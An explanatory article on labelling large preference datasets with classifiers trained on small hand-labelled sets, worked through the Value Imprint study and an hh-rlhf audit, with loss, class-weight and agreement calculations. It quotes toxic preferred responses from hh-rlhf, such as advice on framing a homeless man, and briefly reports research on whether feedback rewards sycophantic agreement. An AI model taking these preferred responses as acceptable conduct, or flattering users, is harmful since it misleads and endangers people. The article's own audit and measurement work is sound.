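# Using small hand-labelled sets to train classifiers that label large preference datasets

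## What is labelled in a preference dataset, and why use a classifier?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more responses and a record of which response somebody preferred. The responses usually come from large language models, and developers use the record to train models to give the kind of answer people chose. Such datasets hold tens of thousands to tens of millions of comparisons, more than any research team can read. Researchers who want to know what a dataset contains, or to extend it, therefore label a small part by hand and use that part to train a classifier, a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of categories. The classifier then labels the rest.

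### A preference pair

The basic unit is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) includes a pair from hh-rlhf, the "helpful and harmless" dataset released by the AI company Anthropic in 2022. The prompt is a short conversation in which a user who claims to be a detective with no leads in a murder case asks whom to frame. The assistant suggests the type of person who is never responsible for the bad things that happen to them. The user then proposes a homeless man who is in jail for public drunkenness, has no alibi and has nobody to miss him. In the chosen response, the assistant asks whether the user is sure, says it seems odd for this man to end up in jail, and adds, "Don't you have any homeless friends you can choose from?" In the rejected response, it suggests also accusing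 the man of an earlier killing, perhaps of another homeless person.

Both answers are toxic. The pair shows only that an annotator found one worse than the other.

The two conversations are identical up to the last response, as in every hh-rlhf pair. Chehbouni and colleagues count an average of about 155 tokens (words or pieces of words) of shared prompt per training pair, followed by 73 tokens of chosen or 70 tokens of rejected response. Roughly two thirds of each conversation is therefore shared. This overlap alone will often lead a classifier that reads whole conversations to give both the same label, so it matters whether a study labels the conversation or only its final response. The dataset has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs, and about 73% of it belongs to the "helpful" portion.

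### How people and models produce the pairs

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic gathered the data. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, which offered two responses at each turn. The worker picked one and the conversation continued, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice or assistance and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful response, so the other one counts as preferred. Anthropic left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" largely to the workers' intuition. It dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest degree of preference, and weighted the rest equally.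 The label for each pair is therefore a single binary choice, which doesn't include the worker's reason or the topic of the conversation.

Other projects collect votes from the public. On compar:IA, a French government website, visitors type any prompt and read the answers of two unnamed models side by side. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor has given feedback (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*).

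Many recent preference pairs involve no human choice. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the roughly 260,000 pairs used to train Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. For 125,000 of them, Olmo 3's developers took the chosen response from a large model and the rejected response from a much smaller one of the same family, assuming that the large model writes better. A GPT model judged another 125,000. The remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations, also synthetic.

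### From pairs to a trained model

Developers use the pairs in two main ways, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set side by side. The older way goes through a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score r. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

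Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. A pair the model ranks correctly by 2 points adds 0.13 to this loss, and one it ranks wrongly by 2 points adds 2.13. Next, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much from its original version.

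Preference optimisation leaves out the separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, the score of a response is β · log(p / p_ref), where p is the probability that the model in training assigns to the response and p_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. With this score in place of r, the loss above applies directly to the language model. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the strongest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. With or without a separate reward model, the label "chosen" alone determines the direction of training, so a wrong label pushes the model towards the worse answer.

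### Too many pairs to read

The table gives the sizes of some datasets in current use. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) gives the counts for UltraFeedback and for Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the Olmo 3 pairs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure for Community Alignment, a Meta dataset whose annotators choose among four responses at a time.

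| Dataset | Size | Source of the preference |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61,135 pairs | scores from GPT-4 |
| hh-rlhf | 169,352 pairs | crowdworkers |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | annotators in five countries |
| compar:IA | over 250,000 votes (February 2026) | visitors to a public website |
| Dolci-Instruct-DPO | 259,922 pairs | mostly a model-size rule or a GPT judge |

At one minute per pair, a single annotator would need about 2,800 hours, or seventy working weeks, to put one label on every pair in hh-rlhf. Having a second annotator check the labels doubles the time, and each new question about the data means labelling every pair again. At the same pace, labelling the 40 million pairs assembled for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) would take more than three hundred working years.

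### Content labels and preference labels

Automatic labelling of these datasets covers two tasks. Content labels identify what a single text contains, such as a topic, a value or a type of harm, and are correct if they follow the codebook (the written categories and rules that annotators use). A preference label marks which of two responses is preferred, and the only standard of correctness is what some person or group would choose. Random guessing gets half of preference labels right, whereas its accuracy on content labels depends on how many categories there are and how common each one is.

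Auditors, who examine datasets that other people built, mainly need content labels. Chehbouni and colleagues categorised preferred responses from the harmless portion of hh-rlhf and found that 43.7% were harmful and 44.5% were unhelpful, for instance because the assistant repeated the question or produced nonsense. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the assistant declined or explained why the request was harmful. The preference labels could not have shown this, because all of these responses had won their pairs.

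Content labels can also explain a pattern in the preferences. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) asked whether human feedback rewards flattery. Their grader was a prompted language model rather than a trained classifier, and it matched the majority of human labels on 275 of 299 test items. In hh-rlhf, the preferred response agreed with the user more than its rival did in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The grader also labelled whether the user's claim was valid. The gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 for invalid moral ones, so much of the apparent preference for agreement in hh-rlhf comes from cases in which the user was right. Other datasets differ, and in votes from Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, the gap for invalid moral claims was 23.4 points.

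Dataset builders need both kinds of label to decide which subjects to include and which pairs to trust. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, had a language model assign each prompt in five open datasets to one of twelve task categories, and had a reward model score both responses. In four of the datasets, the reward model scored the recorded winner higher in only 70–80% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, either the record or the reward model could be wrong. The team used the categories and scores to select a mixture 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks.

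Model trainers mostly want more preference labels, for response pairs that nobody has voted on. A reward model can supply them by scoring both responses and taking the higher-scoring one as the predicted winner.

### The procedure in five steps

Most studies that train a classifier for content labels follow the same sequence. The audit by Chehbouni and colleagues is a compact example.

1. Write a codebook. The team read 400 conversations and derived the categories acceptable, unhelpful and harmful from them.
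2. Label a sample by hand. They drew 10% of the roughly 42,000 preferred conversations in the harmless portion at random and labelled these 4,200 themselves.
3. Train a classifier on the hand-labelled set. They used BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018.
4. Test it on items held out of training. They kept back a tenth of the hand-labelled set and compared the classifier's output with their own labels.
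5. Let the classifier label the rest. It assigned a category to every conversation in the harmless portion.

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) followed the same steps with human values as the categories. The steps are similar for preference labels, except that the voters' choices replace codebook labels and the classifier reads two responses instead of one.

### Why a small hand-labelled set can be enough

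BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook retrained on more text, are encoder models, which turn text into vectors, or lists of numbers. An encoder model cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a vector. In the base version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers and passes through twelve layers. Each layer updates every vector with information from all the others, both earlier and later in the text, so the word "pin" in "pin the murder on him" gets a different vector from "pin" in a sewing pattern. After the twelfth layer, one vector represents the whole text. An added layer uses that vector to compute a score for each category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label.

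Almost everything in such a model comes from pretraining, which needs no hand labels. The developers hide about 15% of the tokens in a huge body of text and adjust the model's weights (its internal numbers) until it predicts the hidden tokens well. This requires vectors that reflect grammar and meaning, so texts on related subjects tend to get similar vectors.

Fine-tuning continues the training on the hand-labelled set. The model predicts a label for each example, and fine-tuning adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, usually over a few passes through the data. For three categories, the new final layer has only 2,307 weights, compared with about 110 million that pretraining has already set. The vectors already reflect that robbing a petrol station and stealing from a shop are related, so the examples only have to show where one category of the codebook ends and the next begins.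 A few hundred or a few thousand examples can be enough for this, but categories that are rare or depend on subtle context need more.

### Scoring the classifier

A model with 110 million weights can memorise a few thousand examples, so its score on its training data is weak evidence of how well it will label new examples. Researchers therefore split the hand-labelled set into a training set, often 80 or 90% of the examples, which they use to adjust the weights, and a test set, which they use only for scoring. They treat the hand labels in the test set as the ground truth.

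Suppose a test set has 200 conversations, of which annotators labelled 40 as harmful. A confusion matrix sets the annotators' labels against the classifier's:

| | Classifier: harmful | Classifier: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators: harmful | 30 | 10 |
| Annotators: not harmful | 20 | 140 |

Accuracy is the share of all items labelled correctly, here (30 + 140) / 200 = 85%. Precision is the share of the classifier's "harmful" labels that are correct, here 30 / 50 = 60%. Recall is the share of the truly harmful items that the classifier labelled "harmful", here 30 / 40 = 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67, and is high only when both are high.

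Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one category is much more common than the others. A program that labels every conversation "not harmful" is 80% accurate on this test set, only five points below the trained classifier, but its recall for harmful conversations is zero. With more than two categories, researchers compute F1 for each category and then average the scores. Macro F1 gives every category equal weight. Weighted F1 weights categories by their number of items, so poor performance on a rare category barely lowers the average.

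For this reason, separate scores for each category are more informative than one overall score. Chehbouni and colleagues' BERT classifier reached 81% accuracy on harmful conversations and 79% on unhelpful ones, but only 52% on acceptable ones, the rarest category and the one the dataset was meant to supply.

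## How do a few thousand hand labels become hundreds of thousands of automatic ones?

*Value Imprint* (NeurIPS 2024), by Obi and four colleagues at Purdue University, examines which human values appear in the data developers use to train AI assistants, and in what proportions. The team labelled 6,501 hh-rlhf records by hand, trained a classifier on them and used it to label 410,284 texts from three datasets, about 63 automatic labels for every hand label. They published enough counts, settings and scores for a reader to recalculate several of the steps.

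### Seven values from 120 papers

The team built the codebook from a literature search. On 31 October 2023, they searched nine journals, including *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, for the phrase "human value" and collected 2,361 items. They removed 35 duplicates, 158 papers they could not access, 425 items that were not research articles and 1,623 that were not meaningfully relevant to values in AI systems, which left 120 papers.

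The team gave each paper one value, the one it mainly discussed, and then grouped similar values under broader headings. Fairness, equity and rights, for example, went under justice. They checked that every narrower value really was a part of its heading and that the values in a group fitted roughly the same ethical tradition. The result was seven categories:

| Value | Main concern | Example of a user's request with this label |
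|---|---|---|
| Information Seeking | information for immediate, practical use | where to get a flu vaccination |
| Wisdom/Knowledge | deeper understanding and skill | which military branch has the most personnel |
| Duty/Accountability | obligations to society and at work | robbing a dentist |
| Civility/Tolerance | character and conduct towards others | comparing Latinos to animals |
| Empathy/Helpfulness | kindness and emotional support | feeling comfortable around people despite anxiety |
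| Well-being/Peace | health, happiness and security | losing ten pounds quickly |
| Justice/Human & Animal Rights | rights, fairness and dignity | buying a slave |

Some of the categories are hard to tell apart. The military question has a one-sentence factual answer, but it counts as Wisdom/Knowledge because the user has no urgent or specific need for the answer. The request about losing weight is for practical steps and could plausibly have been labelled Information Seeking.

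Obi and colleagues made their own list of values rather than using an existing one, such as the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include self-direction and hedonism. They argue that Schwartz's values describe human motivation in general and are hard to apply to an AI system's behaviour. Their own list fits conversations with an assistant better, but it also affects the findings. Two of its seven categories are about information, while a request for a clinic's address has no obvious place in Schwartz's list. A team using his values could not have found that information seeking is the most common value in hh-rlhf. Obi and colleagues accept that another taxonomy would lead to another interpretation. They add that theirs is mainly Western, because of the journals they searched, and that it won't work for preference data about code or mathematics.

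### One dominant value per record

The team drew the 6,501 records at random from hh-rlhf. The five annotators came from India, the United States, Nigeria and Pakistan. Four had graduate-level education, with backgrounds including ethics, computer science and design, and the fifth was an undergraduate in web programming. After several practice rounds, all five labelled the same 200 records, and their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. They then worked through separate batches, met regularly to compare their decisions, and settled disagreements by discussion or by asking a third annotator.

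Every record received exactly one label, for its dominant value. Obi and colleagues call this a limitation because a preference often expresses several values and the choice among them is subjective. Someone who asks how to stay calm in a job interview wants practical information, but the exchange also concerns well-being and perhaps empathy. A single label records only one of these, so a value that often comes second will seem rarer than it is. Because the shares must add up to 100%, a large share for one value also leaves less for the rest.

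The label also applies whether or not the assistant acted on the value. In one record, the user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant suggests changing the definition of a woman and using the word "Wombo" instead. Crowdworkers had preferred this response to the alternative. The team labelled the record Civility/Tolerance and cited it as an example of unethical content among the preferred responses. The conversation is about civility, although the response shows none. The share of records labelled Civility/Tolerance therefore measures how often civility is at stake, including when the assistant was rude.

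### From a text to seven probabilities

The team fine-tuned RoBERTa, the encoder model described above, on 80% of the hand-labelled set, about 5,200 records, and kept 1,300 for testing. For each record, the program keeps at most 128 tokens, and the final layer computes a score z for each of the seven values. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(c) = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_7)).

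During training, the program treats the hand label as the correct value and computes the cross-entropy loss, −log p(correct value). The loss is 0.11 if the model assigns the correct value a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it assigns 10%.

The model was updated after every 64 records, so one pass through the training set, called an epoch, took 82 updates. The team allowed up to eight epochs, or about 650 updates. To keep the model from memorising so few examples, they used dropout, weight decay and early stopping. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the final layer during training, so that the model can't rely on any single one, and weight decay keeps the weights small. Early stopping ended training if the loss on held-out records failed to improve for two epochs, and the team kept the version with the lowest held-out loss.

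Obi and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set. If they used the same 1,300 records to pick the best version and to score it, the published scores are slightly too high, because they would have picked the version that happened to suit those records.

### Making rare values count

Information Seeking and Wisdom/Knowledge together account for 68% of the hand labels, and Justice for only 3%. With the plain loss, a model that never predicted Justice would lose very little. The team therefore multiplied each record's loss by a weight that depends on its category:

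Loss = (1/N) × Σ w(y_i) × (−log p(y_i)),

where N is the number of training records and y_i is the hand label of record i. They computed the weights with scikit-learn, a standard Python library. Its "balanced" setting, the usual choice for this purpose, gives category c the weight

w(c) = N / (K × n_c),

where K is the number of categories and n_c is the number of records in category c. With the published counts for the whole hand-labelled set, Information Seeking gets 6,501 / (7 × 2,403) = 0.39, and Justice gets 6,501 / (7 × 203) = 4.57. The table gives the weights for all seven values, together with the F1 score that the trained classifier reached on each.

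| Value | Hand-labelled records | Share | Class weight | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Seeking | 2,403 | 36.96% | 0.39 | 0.831 |
| Wisdom/Knowledge | 1,999 | 30.75% | 0.46 | 0.815 |
| Duty/Accountability | 619 | 9.52% | 1.50 | 0.813 |
| Civility/Tolerance | 495 | 7.61% | 1.88 | 0.808 |
| Empathy/Helpfulness | 396 | 6.09% | 2.35 | 0.629 |
| Well-being/Peace | 386 | 5.94% | 2.41 | 0.649 |
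| Justice/Human & Animal Rights | 203 | 3.12% | 4.57 | 0.883 |

Each category's weight times its number of records is about 929, so all seven categories have the same total influence on training. An error on one Justice record counts as much in training as the same error on twelve Information Seeking records.

The weights matter most for ambiguous texts. Suppose annotators would label a certain kind of text Information Seeking nine times out of ten and Justice once. Under the plain loss, the best prediction is 90% Information Seeking and 10% Justice. Under the weighted loss, the best prediction for each value is proportional to its weight times its true frequency, which gives 0.39 × 0.9 = 0.35 for Information Seeking and 4.57 × 0.1 = 0.46 for Justice. After rescaling, the best prediction is 57% Justice. When the choice is between these two values, the model should label a text Justice if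 it has more than an 8% chance of being Justice. The model therefore finds more of the rare records but also produces more false alarms.

The team also used weighted random sampling, which draws training records at random but picks those from rare categories more often. If the draws follow the class weights, as is common, a batch of 64 contains about nine records from each category. Each of the roughly 160 Justice records in the training set then comes up between four and five times per epoch, or up to 37 times over eight epochs, while a typical Information Seeking record comes up about three times over all eight. The model trains on a more even mix of categories, but repeating the same few Justice records makes them easier to memorise.

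Either technique balances the categories on its own. Using both corrects for rarity twice, which gives Justice twelve times the total influence of Information Seeking. In the example above, the best prediction for Justice rises from 57% to 94%, and a 1% chance of being Justice would be enough to get the label.

That calculation assumes that the sampler used the class weights and that the model fits the weighted loss perfectly. The weights change little on clear-cut texts, and the published results don't show many false Justice labels. Justice's F1 of 0.883 requires a precision of at least 79%, and the classifier assigned Justice to only 1.76% of the hh-rlhf texts, less than its share of the hand labels. Over-labelling could be a bigger problem for Empathy and Well-being, which have high weights and low F1 scores. But Obi and colleagues report only F1 for each value, not precision or recall,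 so we can't tell whether the errors are false labels or missed ones.

### How often the labels were right

On the test set, the classifier's label matched the hand label for 80% of records. The weighted F1 was 0.802, according to the conference slides by Obi and colleagues. The macro F1 comes to about 0.78. All these figures have a margin of error, which is widest for Justice because it has only about 40 test records.

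Obi and colleagues attribute the low scores for Empathy and Well-being to the small number of examples and expect more hand labels to help. This can't be the whole explanation, because Justice has about half as many records as either and the highest score. Vocabulary probably matters too. Words such as "slave" or a question about hitting a dog point clearly to rights, whereas people ask about anxiety or weight loss in much the same words as other practical advice. If the annotators also found the boundaries between categories hard to draw, more examples would help less than a clearer codebook.

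After the classifier had labelled the three datasets, the team checked 500 of its outputs and judged 84% of them correct. This is slightly better than the test score, but annotators in the test chose labels without knowing the classifier's answer, while in this check they decided whether its answer was correct. People may accept a plausible label that they would not have picked themselves. The paper doesn't break down the 500 outputs by dataset or value, so we can't tell whether the classifier labelled rare values as accurately as common ones. At an accuracy between 80% and 84%, about 66,000 to 82,000 of the 410,284 automatic labels would be wrong.

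### Information values dominate all three datasets

The team applied the classifier to both the chosen and the rejected text of every hh-rlhf pair, which makes 338,704 texts. WebGPT Comparisons, from OpenAI, contains questions with two answers each. The team joined each question to the answer listed first, whether or not people had preferred it. Alpaca GPT-4 consists of instructions with a single output each, so it is not a preference dataset in the sense used here, and its shares describe the content of instruction data. The paper's text gives the shares of three values for every dataset:

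| Texts | Number | Wisdom/Knowledge | Information Seeking | Justice/Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf, chosen | 169,352 | 33.84% | 31.71% | 1.76% |
| hh-rlhf, rejected | 169,352 | 33.71% | 31.82% | 1.76% |
| WebGPT Comparisons | 19,578 | 78.17% | 5.67% | 0.04% |
| Alpaca GPT-4 | 52,002 | 66.56% | 26.45% | 0.17% |

The two information values cover about 66% of hh-rlhf, 84% of WebGPT and 93% of Alpaca GPT-4. Justice is the rarest value in all three datasets. Its 0.04% share of WebGPT is about eight texts, so a handful of errors could double or halve it. The classifier was also trained without any examples from WebGPT or Alpaca GPT-4.

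The overall pattern in hh-rlhf is believable, and much of it probably comes from how Anthropic collected the data. The helpful portion, in which crowdworkers asked for advice or assistance, makes up most of the dataset. Chehbouni and colleagues found that its conversations focus on subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, while those in the harmless portion cover subjects such as digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a compatible result with a different method. They kept 41,787 examples in which the user makes a claim, from hh-rlhf and two other datasets, and allowed several labels per example. Factual claims dominated in hh-rlhf, while Community Alignment contained relatively more claims about morality, relationships and the users themselves. The prominence of information in hh-rlhf therefore doesn't depend entirely on the Purdue team's taxonomy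 or classifier.

Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on such data will handle questions of justice or empathy poorly. They concede that an imbalance need not cause poor performance in every use. They are more concerned about variety, because a dataset with few justice records can't cover the many forms that questions of justice take. They did not train a model to test this. In the documentation for their dataset, they ask users to treat the classifier's output as a guide to better data curation, not as an absolute measurement.

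### Why chosen and rejected texts have the same shares

The two hh-rlhf rows are strikingly similar. Their shares of Wisdom/Knowledge differ by 0.13 percentage points, or about 220 texts out of 169,352. The gap is 0.11 points for Information Seeking, and there is none for Justice. This similarity could have several causes, which can all be true at once, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the crowdworkers' choices had nothing to do with values.

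The simplest explanation is that the labels mostly describe the topic. The chosen and rejected texts share the whole conversation up to the last response, and the codebook's examples suggest that the user's request usually determines the value. When a user asks about hitting a dog, the conversation concerns animal rights whether the assistant objects or offers tips. In the murder case described earlier, any sensible annotator would give both texts the same value. A perfect classifier would then produce equal shares for the chosen and rejected texts, even if the crowdworkers had strong and consistent moral reasons for every choice.

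The 128-token limit may also be a technical cause, although this is an inference from published averages and Obi and colleagues do not report it. The average hh-rlhf prompt is about 155 tokens by Chehbouni and colleagues' count, which already exceeds the limit, and the response comes after the prompt. Standard software cuts long texts at the end and uses two of the 128 tokens to mark where the text begins and ends. When a prompt exceeds 126 tokens, the classifier therefore receives none of the response, so the chosen and rejected texts become identical inputs and must get the same label.

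How often this happened is uncertain. A few very long conversations can raise an average, so more than half of the prompts could still be under the limit. Prompts average 167 tokens in the helpful portion of the dataset and, by subtraction from the total, about 119 in the harmless portion. Because both prompts and responses are shorter in the harmless portion, more of its responses would be kept. Token counts also differ slightly between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens.

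Preprocessing makes the estimate even less certain. The slides by Obi and colleagues list the removal of stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "to". If the team removed them before classification, a 155-token prompt could shrink to well under 126 tokens and leave room for the response. But many standard stop-word lists include "not" and "no", and a refusal without its "not" can look like an offer to help. Counting the texts that exceed the limit after preprocessing would settle how much truncation contributed. Keeping the last 128 tokens instead of the first would guarantee that the classifier receives most of the response.

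Equal totals can also hide differences within pairs. Suppose 10,000 pairs have a chosen text about well-being and a rejected text about information, and another 10,000 have the reverse. The totals for chosen and rejected texts would match exactly, although the labels differed in 20,000 pairs. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) labelled the chosen and rejected responses separately in a combination of four datasets, including hh-rlhf, and selected the pairs in which exactly one response expressed a given value. The totals were almost equal. The chosen response expressed fairness in 6,286 of these pairs and the rejected response in 6,132. For creativity, the figures were 15,570 and 15,209.

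Finding out which explanation matters most in *Value Imprint* would require the fraction of pairs whose two texts have the same label, which column totals alone can't show. A fraction close to 100% would point to shared topics or truncation. A lower fraction would mean that differences cancel out in the totals, or that the classifier is unstable and assigns different labels to nearly identical texts.

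### Do the two responses differ in values at all?

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied the same question through political and moral stances. They selected records from hh-rlhf and UltraFeedback on eleven topics, including immigration and abortion, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each as supporting, opposing or neutral on its topic. Two authors checked 100 of GPT-4o's decisions on model answers and agreed with 92%. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected texts differed little in stance and more in style, such as length or tone. *Value Drifts* cites *Value Imprint* as consistent with this finding. But the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers also asked GPT-4o about the stance of the conversation, which may include the prompt that both texts share.

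Their training experiments avoid this problem by measuring what a model learns from the pairs. After DPO on UltraFeedback, the probability that a model's answers supported immigration rose by only 0.02. The team also generated 9,453 new pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supporting response counted as chosen, DPO raised the probability of support for immigration by 0.53 in a small Llama model. Since the training method could change a model's stance, the small effect of UltraFeedback must come largely from the data. For these eleven topics, the values in standard preference pairs do seem to be similar, and not only because of how a classifier labels them.

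Finer labels on the responses alone show differences that broad categories hide. In the pairs selected by Arora and colleagues, deception appeared in the rejected response 62% of the time and violence 64% of the time, as expected if people tend to reject such answers. Honesty was also slightly more common in rejected responses, at 55%, which is harder to explain and could be due to labelling errors. Three people checked 100 examples of each value to see whether it was really present. On average, the automatic label was right 77% of the time, ranging from 99% for violence to 38% for empathy. Arora and colleagues suggest that people expect empathy from every chatbot and only notice it when a response goes beyond the usual politeness. Empathy was also the weakest category in *Value Imprint*, even though the two studies used different models and definitions.

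### What later studies changed

Arora's team departed from the Purdue design by labelling only the values the assistant expresses in a response and allowing any number of them. They also trained no classifier. Instead, they prompted a Mistral language model to list the values, and people labelled examples only to check the result. Most studies from 2025 and 2026 that label values in preference data have also moved to prompted models.

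Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, labelled each pair as a unit. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave. For each value and each pair, they asked whether one response was clearly more in line with the value than the other. The prompt can't create a difference between the responses, because both share it. From hh-rlhf and five other datasets, they collected 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values, and models trained on those pairs consistently moved towards the intended value. Public preference data therefore contains usable differences, even where the overall shares of chosen and rejected texts look the same. The other 17 values were too rare in the data to fill a training set, which supports the concern of Obi and colleagues about poor coverage.

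Other work starts from the preferences and identifies the traits associated with them. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scores each trait by whether preferred responses show more or less of it, with zero meaning no relation. Greater length scores 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in votes from public model-comparison sites. Preferred responses tend to be more polite in the first two datasets but not in the public votes. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues label a dataset for desired values and unwanted features, then use regression to estimate how much each one raises or lowers a reward model's score. A value equally common in chosen and rejected texts could still raise the score once the regression accounts for other features, such as length.

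Researchers still use trained classifiers, and *PrefPalette* (2025) is the closest successor to the Purdue team's work in this respect. It trains predictors for 19 attributes (nine norms of style and Schwartz's ten values) and feeds their output into a model that predicts which response people prefer, whereas the Purdue team only counted its content labels. Outside preference data, Borenstein and colleagues labelled more than six million Reddit posts with Schwartz's values to compare online communities. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) discusses this use and warns that good classification scores do not guarantee accurate counts.

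## How reliable are the hand labels themselves?

A classifier's test score measures how often it reproduces the hand labels, whether or not they are correct, so the score is only as meaningful as the labels. The labels should be reliable, meaning that another person using the same codebook would assign the same ones, and valid, meaning that each category captures what its name describes. Researchers usually check reliability by having two or more people label the same items independently, but no single statistic measures validity.

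### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items to which both annotators gave the same label. It can be high for an uninteresting reason. If two people each call 90% of conversations harmless without reading them, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a measure for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. To find P_e, multiply the two annotators' shares for each category and add up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

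Suppose two annotators agree on 90 of 100 conversations. If each labels 50 conversations harmful, the agreement expected by chance (P_e) is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If each labels only ten harmful, P_e rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.44. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes a low kappa despite high raw agreement as the kappa paradox. The lower score is partly justified, because in the second case the annotators labelled 15 different conversations harmful between them but agreed on only five of those.

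Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

For unordered categories, D_o is the share of label pairs on the same item that differ. D_e is the share that would differ if the pairs were drawn at random from all the labels, regardless of item or annotator. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. For ordered categories, such as ratings from 1 to 5, it can count a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

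The two measures also calculate chance agreement differently. Kappa uses each annotator's own category shares, while alpha pools everyone's labels, which lowers alpha when annotators use a category at different rates. If one annotator labels 60% of conversations harmful, the other labels 40% harmful, and they agree on 70% of conversations, kappa is 0.42 and alpha is 0.40. James calls the measures equivalent for two annotators with no missing labels, but they are only approximately equivalent, and only when the two annotators use each category at similar rates. Neither measure can detect a mistake that all the annotators share.

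### The hh-rlhf audit and its 400 second labels

Chehbouni and colleagues audited hh-rlhf because developers used it widely even though the quality of its feedback and its effect on safety were unclear. They first grouped the prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke the model. Nine of the ten groups covered topics such as theft, racist language, drugs or violence. The tenth, "irrelevant", included a question about the noises dinosaurs made.

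They then labelled about 4,200 of the preferred conversations with the three categories introduced earlier. The table defines each category and sets its share beside the BERT classifier's accuracy:

| Category | What the assistant does | Share of hand labels | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% | 52% |
| Unhelpful | produces nonsense, repeats the query, fails to understand or asks for more information | 44.5% | 79% |
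| Harmful | answers the harmful request explicitly, or expresses harmful opinions about minority groups | 43.7% | 81% |

In an acceptable example, a user calls old people dirty and a burden, and the assistant says this sounds unfair and offers to talk about it. In an unhelpful one, the user asks for a list of perverse words and the assistant prints a placeholder where a word should be. In a harmful one, the user asks how to pay an illegal immigrant off the books, and the assistant recommends buying a slave on the dark web.

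Because the conversations were long, the team labelled each one only once. To examine possible disagreement, they labelled 400 again and obtained a kappa of 0.50, which they call moderate. They don't report the raw agreement, but the category totals are enough to estimate it. One set of labels has 184 unhelpful, 162 harmful and 54 acceptable conversations, which adds up to 400. The other has 183, 170 and 60, which adds up to 413, so at least one published count must be wrong. With the shares as printed,

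P_e = 0.460 × 0.443 + 0.405 × 0.412 + 0.135 × 0.145 = 0.39,

and rearranging the formula for kappa gives

P_o = P_e + κ × (1 − P_e) = 0.39 + 0.50 × 0.61 = 0.695.

Subtracting the surplus 13 from any one of the three counts still gives between 69% and 70% agreement, so the misprint barely changes the result. The two sets of labels agreed on roughly 280 conversations and differed on 120.

Despite those 120 differences, the totals for each category are nearly the same. Chehbouni and colleagues take this as a sign that the categorisation is reliable. The similar totals do support the shares they report, since differences in one direction largely cancelled those in the other. They are weaker evidence that the labels are suitable for training the classifier, which learns from individual labels. If a second reader would have changed three labels in ten, many of the training examples are doubtful.

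### Why 0.85 and 0.50 are hard to compare

*Value Imprint* reports an alpha of 0.85 for its seven values, far above the audit's 0.50. The gap remains without the correction for chance. If the 200 records checked had the same mix of values as the full hand-labelled set, two labels drawn at random would differ 75% of the time. An alpha of 0.85 would then mean that pairs of annotators agreed on 89% of records, compared with about 70% in the audit.

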